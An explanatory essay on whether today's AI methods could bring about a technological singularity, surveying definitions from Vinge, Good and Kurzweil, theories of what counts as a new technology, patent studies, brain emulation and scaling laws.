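# Can Existing Technologies Produce a Technological Singularity, or Are New Ones Required?

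## What a singularity is and what the question asks

A technological singularity is a period of technological change so fast and self-reinforcing that nobody living before it could predict life after it. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word its present use. In a 1983 magazine article, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what lay beyond that point to the centre of a black hole. The article is the earliest citation in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry for *Singularity*.

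Most people who expect a singularity now think AI will bring it about, because AI that can do intellectual work might also be able to improve AI. They disagree about whether more computing power and steady refinement of existing AI methods will be enough, or whether somebody must first invent something new.

### Three senses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were conflating three separate ideas under the name "singularity": accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

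The idea of accelerating change comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly that it permanently transforms human life. He argues that people miss it because they judge the future by the recent past, and an exponential curve looks flat for most of its length. In his example, the owner of a lake sees lily pads on less than 1 per cent of the water and goes away for a few weeks. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to cover the lake. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. Nothing in his forecast becomes infinite. The forecast includes new technologies, because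 he expects each one to take over as its predecessor levels off.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He compared this change to an earlier one in evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would outpace us by a similar margin. He thought science fiction writers had already run into the difficulty of predicting such a future, because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not imagine. He took von Neumann's use of "singularity" to mean only ordinary progress speeding up. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never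 properly absorbed", which he did not count as a singularity.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

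Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, handle ordinary language with ease, and learn by positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor, as a child does. This roughly describes the AI of 2026. But the resemblance is weak evidence that today's AI is enough, because Good also thought designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought, and he suggested linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters. He declined to guess about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

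Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these three ideas support one another, while the bold versions tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that progress will keep its old pace even with much faster minds directing it, and that we can predict what those minds will do. Kurzweil's readers may grant the first assumption, but Good's and Vinge's readers have reason to reject one or both.

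The choice of definition also changes what it means to ask whether existing technologies are enough. If the singularity is accelerating change, it consists of a steady supply of new technologies, and the question is whether they will keep coming. If it is an intelligence explosion, the question is mainly whether people can use existing technologies to build the first machine that is better than they are at designing machines. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is roughly Kurzweil's sense of the term, and it could be true before any explosion of the kind Good described.

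### Good's argument in three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

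1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises hold, superintelligence will follow. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

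Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate a machine closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The step to AI+ assumes that the makers of AI can readily improve the method that produced it. The step to AI++ is Good's argument. It assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He thinks this thesis is the most promising one for an opponent to challenge.

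Chalmers says these arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He names brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as candidates, and doubted only direct programming. In 2010 he thought that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

According to Chalmers, the argument strictly needs only an ability that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. Programming ability might be enough. If other abilities that people care about, such as doing science, rise along with it, they will take off too. The argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, or a machine that matches people at everything, so an AI that was excellent at AI research but unable to fold laundry could still start the process.

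Vinge had left the technology equally open, and thought the number of possible routes was a reason for confidence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He remarked that every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and on that basis he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

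This was an early form of the view that an existing trend will be enough, and Vinge saw how it might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with an estimate that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway progress. He also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would prove much easier than building AI from scratch. So far AI has advanced much further than intelligence amplification, and the debate about existing technologies is now mostly about how developers build AI.

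### How developers build today's AI

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

The first stage is pretraining. A language model processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and predicts what comes next. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have made it better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting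 model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

Developers then tune the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores reflect what people prefer. In mathematics and programming, the scores can often come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

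A third ingredient is extra computation while the model is in use. Developers let the model work through a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once offered a sugar cube, while a reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from tuning and this extra computation rather than from larger models alone. Developers also connect models to software that lets them browse the web, run programs and keep notes, and call the result an agent.

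Companies publish few details, but the outline of how they train models stayed the same through 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, describes pretraining on a mixture of internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, followed by further tuning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

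After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer trains it on code up to some date, freezes the weights, tests it and releases it, and users work with that same model for months. If a user corrects it during a conversation, the correction may help as long as the conversation remains in the model's input, but it does not change the weights.

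New learning tends to overwrite what a model's weights already hold, so leaving the training switched on does not solve the problem. Researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news site Transformer. *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately while the cortex adjusts more slowly. Developers work around the problem with periodic rounds of further training. Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what they learned before. Whether this requires a new invention is one of the main points of disagreement.

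### Three questions in one

The question of whether existing technologies can produce a singularity combines at least three others. Can existing AI methods (the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation just described) produce AI that does research as well as people? Would such AI then improve itself explosively? And would that improvement change the physical world without further inventions?

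The question about research sets a high bar, which AI does not meet just by helping researchers or by beating them on set problems. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, though newer models have come out since.

A system that met this standard might still not set off an explosion. One reason, which Chalmers considers, is that the gains may shrink with each generation. Suppose that by 2029 a company's models can do everything its human researchers do, and that nobody had to invent a new method to get there. The models design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. That successor manages a gain of only 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Progress never quite stops, but the gains compound to only about 21 per cent. Existing methods would then have automated the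 research without producing explosive improvement. If every generation had instead gained 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original models, on whatever scale one uses. Working out which pattern real AI research would follow requires growth equations and evidence.

Someone can just as consistently give the opposite answers, that today's methods will never yield a competent researcher and that the right method, once found, would lead to superintelligence very quickly.

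Whether a singularity needs new physical technology is a separate question. An intelligence explosion inside data centres would still have to act through laboratories, factories and power stations before most people's lives changed beyond prediction. Kurzweil's forecast of radical wealth relied on nanotechnology devices that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. Nobody had built such devices when he wrote, but he expected them in the 2020s.

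The three questions do not neatly classify every case. Existing AI might be worse at research than people but still help them find the method that succeeds. Whether existing technology would then have produced the singularity depends on what counts as a new technology.

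## What counts as a new technology

Inventors make almost everything out of things that already exist. The first jet engines contained compressors, turbines and fuel pumps, all of which engineers had built before. One person could therefore say that the jet engine was nothing new, and another could answer that no aircraft had ever flown that way. They would disagree only about what "new" means. Arguments about AI often go the same way, because people use different tests of newness without saying so.

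### Principles, paradigms and parts

In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, which includes algorithms and methods as well as machines. Each technology has a base principle, which is the idea of using some effect for that purpose. Radar's base principle, for example, is to use the radio waves that metal objects reflect to find those objects at a distance. Arthur calls a technology radically novel if it achieves its purpose by a different base principle from the one people used before. Radar was radically novel because people in the 1930s had detected aircraft beyond the horizon by listening for them. James Watt's steam engine was not radically novel, because it added a separate condenser but still worked on Thomas Newcomen's principle. Arthur adds that an improvement like Watt's can matter more to the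 economy than a radically novel technology.

He admits that people will often disagree about whether a principle is new to a purpose. His own account of how technologies are built suggests one reason. Each part of a machine has a job to do, so it is itself a technology with its own principle, and parts contain other parts, sometimes five or six layers deep. The same advance can therefore be an invention at one layer and an improvement at the layer above. Watt's condenser was a new way of condensing steam and also a better part for a steam engine. Many advances in AI can likewise be described both ways.

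A technology made from old parts can still be new in Arthur's sense. In a later talk, *DOES TECHNOLOGY EVOLVE?*, Arthur (2009) described technology as growing mainly by combining existing building blocks into new ones, and occasionally by using newly discovered phenomena to create further blocks.

The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi looks instead at how a whole profession works. His *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) adapted the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. *Capabilities Accumulation and Development* (Dosi and Yu, 2018) restates the idea, describing a technological paradigm as the shared knowledge, design concepts and habits of search that engineers bring to a class of problems. The paradigm keeps their efforts moving in a fairly steady direction, which Dosi calls a trajectory. When the paradigm changes, engineers start trying to improve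 different things. The makers of thermionic valves, the glass tubes of early electronics, worried about heat loss, vacuum, size and reliability. After solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered far more.

Dosi and Yu call every advance along a trajectory "normal", however big or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for changes of paradigm. By that rule, decades of Moore's law were normal progress. An intelligence explosion could be too, if each generation of AI only refined the basic design of the one before, so we can't judge whether a technology is new by the size of its effect.

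Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark wanted to know why successful firms sometimes fail when a product changes only slightly. Their paper *Architectural Innovation* (1990) separates a product's components from the way they fit together, which gives four kinds of innovation. Most of the paper's examples concern a company that makes large ceiling fans. For this company, a better blade is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, because it brings in compressors and refrigerants and connects everything differently. A portable fan is an architectural innovation, because it uses much the same blade, motor and controls in a new arrangement. A modular innovation replaces the concept behind a component but leaves the connections alone, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone.

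Architectural innovations can badly damage established companies. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors introduced copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than its own but used little new science. Xerox had invented the core technologies, yet it took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. A future AI system that contains only familiar parts could therefore still be a large step. Henderson and Clark also warn that their categories are matters of degree.

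The loosest test comes from research on "emerging technologies". Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, compared twelve studies that define the term and found that only two explicitly mention radical novelty. They include it among five attributes of an emerging technology, along with fast growth, coherence over time, prominent impact and uncertainty. They follow Arthur on new principles, but they also accept that an existing technology can become radically novel when people put it to a new use. Laboratories first used wireless equipment to measure electromagnetic waves. People later used it to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and then to transmit voices. By this test, a language model that took over the running of a research laboratory might count as a new technology even if nobody had changed its weights.

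### How often inventions are original

The US Patent Office classifies inventions by detailed codes that researchers can count. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed the US patents granted between 1790 and 2010. An examiner assigns each patent one or more codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty, and the office adds a code when the existing ones do not fit. There were about 161,000 codes by 2010. *The language of invention* (2015), a Santa Fe Institute news article about the study, compares the codes to words and an invention to a phrase. An inventor can introduce a new word, combine known words into a new phrase, or reuse an existing phrase.

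Until about 1870, the numbers of technology codes, combinations of codes and patents all grew exponentially together. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly while patents and combinations kept growing. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies. Some 77 per cent of all the patents carry at least two codes. About 60 per cent of new patents introduce a combination that no earlier patent had, and about 40 per cent reuse an old one. That ratio has held for nearly two hundred years.

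Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, also used patent codes and found that wholly original technologies are rare. Unlike the earlier study, they found that reuse of existing capabilities has risen steadily and has recently overtaken recombination as the source of novelty for most inventions. Strumsky and Lobo also co-wrote the earlier study, so the exact shares seem to depend more on the counting rule than on who is counting. Kim et al. (2016) measured how unusual each pairing of codes was compared with earlier patents. They found that patenting was becoming more conventional, with occasional unexpected crossovers, and that patents adding something novel to conventional parts received more citations.

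Patents are an imperfect guide to newness in Arthur's sense. Each patent covers a single invention made of closely related parts, so a company can patent the components of a jet engine but not the engine itself, as Youn and colleagues point out. The turbojet is one of Arthur's main examples of a radical invention, but patent records would show only its components. The patent for recombinant DNA, an undisputed breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

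Part of the slowdown after 1870 may also be an artefact of the patent record. In the early decades, inventors were rushing to patent technologies that already existed. And when the patent office creates a code, it also applies it to every older patent that used the technology, so a capability that examiners recognised late can enter the record at an early date. Even so, new codes are rare. If most steps towards some future AI resemble most past inventions, they will combine known methods. But we cannot tell from a count of inventions whether one of the rare exceptions will be indispensable.

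### How AI researchers draw the line

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, introduced the idea of "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that could replicate human behaviour but was built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn which approach succeeds and many details of how to design and train large models. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, and thought safety researchers should study it because they could begin at once with methods they already had.

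People often use "prosaic AI" more narrowly, for AI built with the techniques developers already use. The two meanings now cover different technologies. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared a few months after Christiano was writing in 2016. It was a departure from prosaic AI if the term means the methods of 2016 on a larger scale. But it probably fits if the term means AI without new ideas about intelligence, since it improved how networks process text and did not depend on a theory of the mind.

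*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), draws a different line. It takes the current paradigm to be the recipe described earlier, applied to large transformers whose parameters stay frozen after training, and reports a fairly broad consensus that this is not enough for human-level AGI. The paper calls a missing piece an evolution of the paradigm if a very large community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Examples include continual learning, near-unlimited context and robust decision-making in interactive environments. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure. The paper's examples include spiking neurons, analogue computing, pretraining based on reinforcement learning, and explicit world models (representations of how an environment behaves, which a system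 can use to plan).

Genewein and colleagues want this distinction for forecasting, and it is useful there because outsiders can follow progress on a problem that thousands of people are attacking but can say very little about a design nobody has thought of. It gives odd results as a test of whether a technology is new. Frozen parameters are part of the current paradigm as they define it, yet continual learning, which could unfreeze them, counts as an evolution. World models count as a possible shift when they are explicit and as an evolution when they are internal to an agent. Elsewhere in their report, they include continual learning in the current paradigm and suggest that the paradigm might then reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. Whether the current paradigm is insufficient or possibly sufficient therefore depends largely on whether continual learning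 is counted as part of it.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats newness as a matter of degree. He places AI methods on an evolutionary tree and compares them by how recently they shared an ancestor. His landmarks on the way to current language models are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned with human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. People who think AGI needs a new paradigm can then specify where it would branch off. Alexander places the branch favored by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, just before language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander then uses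 the ages of the branches to estimate how long a replacement might take.

The tree makes vague disagreements more precise, but technologies, unlike most animals, do not descend from a single line. Marcus's hybrid would have at least two parents. It is a fairly close relative of a chatbot if we trace it only through its deep learning side, but that ignores what the other parent contributed. If Arthur and the patent researchers are right that invention is mostly combination, most new technologies will have more than one parent.

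### Five cases

Five methods show how much the tests differ. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, replaced networks that read text one word at a time and kept a running summary. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model relate each word directly to the others. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for chains of thought that end in correct answers. Continual learning, described in the previous section, remains unsolved at the scale of leading models. LeCun's JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) predicts abstract descriptions of missing data instead of the words or pixels themselves. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what the brain does.

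Some of the verdicts below are the test authors' own, such as DeepMind's on continual learning and Alexander's dates. Most come from applying each test to cases its authors never discussed, and a reader could contest several of them.

| Test | Transformer | Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Continual learning | JEPA | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur: a new base principle? | Yes for processing text, no for machine learning as a whole | Debatable | Depends on the method | Debatable | Yes |
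| Dosi and Yu: a new paradigm? | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on the method | Yes, if it displaces language models | Yes |
| Henderson and Clark: which kind? | Modular | Architectural | Depends on the method | Between modular and radical | Radical |
| Rotolo and colleagues: new principle or new use? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano: a new idea about intelligence? | No | No | Probably not | Debatable | No |
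| Genewein and colleagues: evolution or shift? | Already in the paradigm | Already in the paradigm | Evolution | Shift if its world model is explicit | Shift |
| Astral Codex Ten: latest ancestor shared with chatbots? | 2017 | 2024 | Today's models, if it builds on them | 2010 or 2017 | 1950s |

Brain emulation would not count as a new technology under Christiano's wording, because a team could in theory copy a brain neuron by neuron without learning how it thinks, and so without any new idea about intelligence. It would be strange to call emulation prosaic when it would rest on different science, equipment and principles from current AI, but Christiano's definition concerns the understanding of intelligence.

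AI researchers call any network design an "architecture", so to them the transformer was plainly a new one. In Henderson and Clark's terms, however, it is closer to a modular innovation than an architectural one, because developers swapped one kind of network for another and went on training it to predict text. Arthur's problem of layers arises here too, since someone looking inside the network could reasonably disagree. Researchers had already added attention to the older word-by-word networks, and the transformer's designers rearranged these known parts by keeping the attention and removing the word-by-word reading.

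Reasoning models also combine existing techniques, namely pretrained networks, reinforcement learning and written-out intermediate steps. The best argument for calling the result a new paradigm comes from Dosi's remark that engineers start to improve different things when a paradigm changes. Developers now care about how much computation a model uses for each answer, which hardly featured in their plans in 2020. But they kept their earlier concerns, including pretraining, so normal progress seems the better description.

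Most of the tests cannot yet classify continual learning. The tests from Arthur, Dosi, and Henderson and Clark all depend on what a technology contains, and nobody knows what a successful method will contain. DeepMind's test can classify it in advance only because that test depends on who is doing the research.

JEPA's place on Alexander's tree depends on whether the branch is called "large language models" or "transformers". LeCun rejects large language models as the route to AGI, and on that basis JEPA's common ancestor with them is the deep learning of 2010. But LeCun's group at Meta built its JEPA models for images and video out of transformers, so the common ancestor is the transformer of 2017.

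### When the definition decides the answer

Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory gives a language model a second network that stores each day's experience. Each night, the system merges the useful parts into the main model's weights without damaging what was already there. With this addition, AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. Someone who thought existing methods were enough could point out that the laboratory still pretrained a transformer on human text, and that DeepMind had listed continual learning as an evolution. A sceptic could reply that nobody knew how to merge experience this way in 2026, and that language models fell short until somebody invented the method. Both would be right, and no experiment could settle their remaining disagreement, which is about what counts as a new technology.

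Either side can guarantee its conclusion by how it defines "new technology." If only a break with neural networks counts as new, nearly every scenario will count as a singularity produced by existing technology, because Alexander and many others expect AGI to use neural networks whatever else changes. If any new combination of methods counts, about six in ten patents and probably every major AI model qualify. A singularity would then require new technology only in the trivial sense that next year's phones do.

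"Existing" also needs a cutoff date. In 2022 a sceptic could have said that language models lacked a way to reason through hard problems and that somebody would have to invent one. By 2026 reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was part of the standard recipe, and believers in existing methods could count it as one of them. If every invention counts as existing once it arrives, the claim that existing methods are enough can never be proved wrong. Published proposals are also hard to classify. JEPA has been described in papers and built into working models, but nobody has used it to build a general researcher. Arthur treats invention as the whole process of turning a principle into something that serves a purpose, and by that standard the invention of JEPA as a route to AGI is unfinished.

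From here on, a new technology in AI means a paradigm shift in roughly Dosi's sense, in which developers replace the basic design they were using in late 2026. That design combines pretraining on human data, reinforcement learning and extra computation. Improvements within it count as existing technology, however important they are. Arthur's question about principles, whether a system gets its abilities in a different way, helps with the hard cases. A form of attention that needs less computation is an improvement, while brain emulation is a new technology. JEPA would be new if it replaced pretrained language models as the main source of general ability, even if it used transformers. It would be an improvement if developers just added it to a language model.

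Continual learning can be an existing technology or a new one, depending on how it is done. A model that keeps notes, or that its developers retrain every week in the usual way, still has the same basic design, so it counts as existing technology. So does the imaginary system of 2028, which adds a part without replacing any. A system that learned most of what it knew from its own experience, with little or no pretraining on human data, would be a new technology.

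This choice favours the view that existing methods are enough, because it counts improvements nobody has made yet as part of those methods, and sceptics could fairly object. But it also makes the view testable. The view is wrong if the first AI to match human researchers gets its abilities mainly by some other route, even if that AI contains many familiar parts.

The same test applies to physical technology. Factories, robots and power stations of the present kinds would count as existing technology, even in enormous numbers. The nanotechnology devices in Kurzweil's forecast would be new, because they would make goods by a principle that no factory now uses.

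## The view that existing AI methods are enough

People who hold this view think a singularity doesn't require replacing the basic design of today's AI. They expect that design to keep producing more capable systems as companies add more chips, data and many small refinements. The reasoning is older than language models, and an early, detailed version was about copying the human brain.

### Copying a brain without a theory of intelligence

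In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on whole brain emulation for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) presents a roadmap based on the results. A team would cut a preserved brain into pieces and scan them in fine detail. Software would trace the cells and connections in the images and estimate how each one behaves. A computer would then simulate them together, and if the model was faithful enough, it would act like the original brain.

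The roadmap's central hypothesis is that the team would need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. It would not need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if the brain uses synchronised waves of activity to bind an object's features into one concept, a correct simulation of the neurons would produce those waves even if the team did not know about them. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the team would need some understanding, if only to know which data to collect.

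The hypothesis also assumes that detail below some level doesn't matter. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in the computer's circuits, because only the stored bits and the operations on them matter. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the brain's cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

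"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" uses trends in computing to estimate when the human brain could be simulated at different levels of detail. Simulating its spiking neurons in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second. A million-dollar machine would reach that in 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or in 2042 at the slower pace of ordinary computers. Adding the electrical state of every small compartment of every neuron would raise the requirement to 10^22 and move the dates to 2033 and 2068. A billion-dollar project could get there 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend and 19 years sooner on the ordinary-computer trend. The paper concludes that if this electrical level is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

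Computing power was the easier part to forecast. The roadmap also called for much more automated scanning and for a way to infer how a neuron behaves from how it looks. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with the roadmap's estimate of 100 billion in a human brain.

Emulation would be a new technology, but its supporters, like today's believers in scaling, bet that steady progress in measurable quantities could make up for the lack of a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI here because AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success, though within about a decade those researchers had what appeared to be one.

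### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern he saw repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that used more computation overtook it. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human chess knowledge, and something similar happened later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insights mattered less than the falling cost of computation. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

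Genewein and colleagues suggest that more computation may help because learning is a search through possible models of the world and planning is a search through possible futures, so more computation allows more of both. But they also note that brute-force search fails on nearly every problem outside toy examples, including chess. Strong programs depend on heuristics and approximations that let them skip most of the possibilities, so computation helps only after somebody has made the search efficient. A defender of Sutton can answer that networks now learn many of those shortcuts from data, but people still had to design networks that could learn them.

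The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a simple network design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour by training larger and larger networks on varied data. Such behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at so many different predictions. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and otherwise much like it, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input.

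Gwern's explanation starts with what a model has to learn to predict text. The first, easy improvements come from learning common letters and words, then grammar, then widely known facts. Most of the remaining errors occur where predicting the next word depends on following the meaning of the preceding text. For example, a model can reliably predict the last line of a long calculation only if it can do the calculation.

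Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for this view in AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent devised by one of them, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but training a huge network to compress text about almost everything roughly approximates its way of predicting, and extra computation for planning could supply some of the rest. The researchers call these arguments incomplete. The theory also gives no estimate of how much computation a good enough approximation would need, so it is easier to read as a case that existing methods could work than as a forecast that they will.

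### What ten times more computation buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured how a language model's errors shrink as its training grows. Their result for computation has a simple form:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) on average. C is the amount of training computation, assuming the developer divides it sensibly between a larger network and more data. C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to their measurements. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows, and Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05.

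Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and its developer trains a successor with ten times the computation. C₀ cancels out, and the loss is divided by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which reduces it by 11 per cent to roughly 1.78. In the usual units, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.78 corresponds to choosing among 5.9.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each halving of the error takes a million times as much computation, which follows from an exponent of 0.05. He considers this a rather bad relationship, even though it has held over many orders of magnitude. Later versions of the formula also include a minimum error, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is.

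Believers in scaling are more impressed by the regularity of the gains. A company that can forecast the result of a training run before paying for it can justify a much larger run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists scaling laws and computing trends among the few inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value. It also warns that the field has no record of resolved AGI forecasts to check its methods against.

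A more serious objection is that the formula forecasts prediction error, while a singularity depends on abilities. Nobody knows what loss corresponds to being able to run a research programme. Gwern's argument is a partial reply, because a new ability may barely change the average loss. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a text can be predicted only by working through an argument. If a new model learns to do this and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.04, or 2 per cent of a loss of 2.0. An 11 per cent cut could include several such gains, but it could also consist entirely of slightly better guesses about people's names, and the formula can't be used to tell which.

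The other reply is to measure abilities directly. Genewein and colleagues recommend "benchmark stitching", which puts different models and tests on a common scale so that researchers can extrapolate the combined results. They note that some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and that at least some of these jumps may have been artefacts of how researchers scored the tests. Trends in test scores are better evidence than the loss, but they support the scaling view only as far as the tests resemble the research that AI would have to take over.

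### Tenfold a year

The scaling view also depends on computation continuing to grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

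Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For each copy of a model that companies can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

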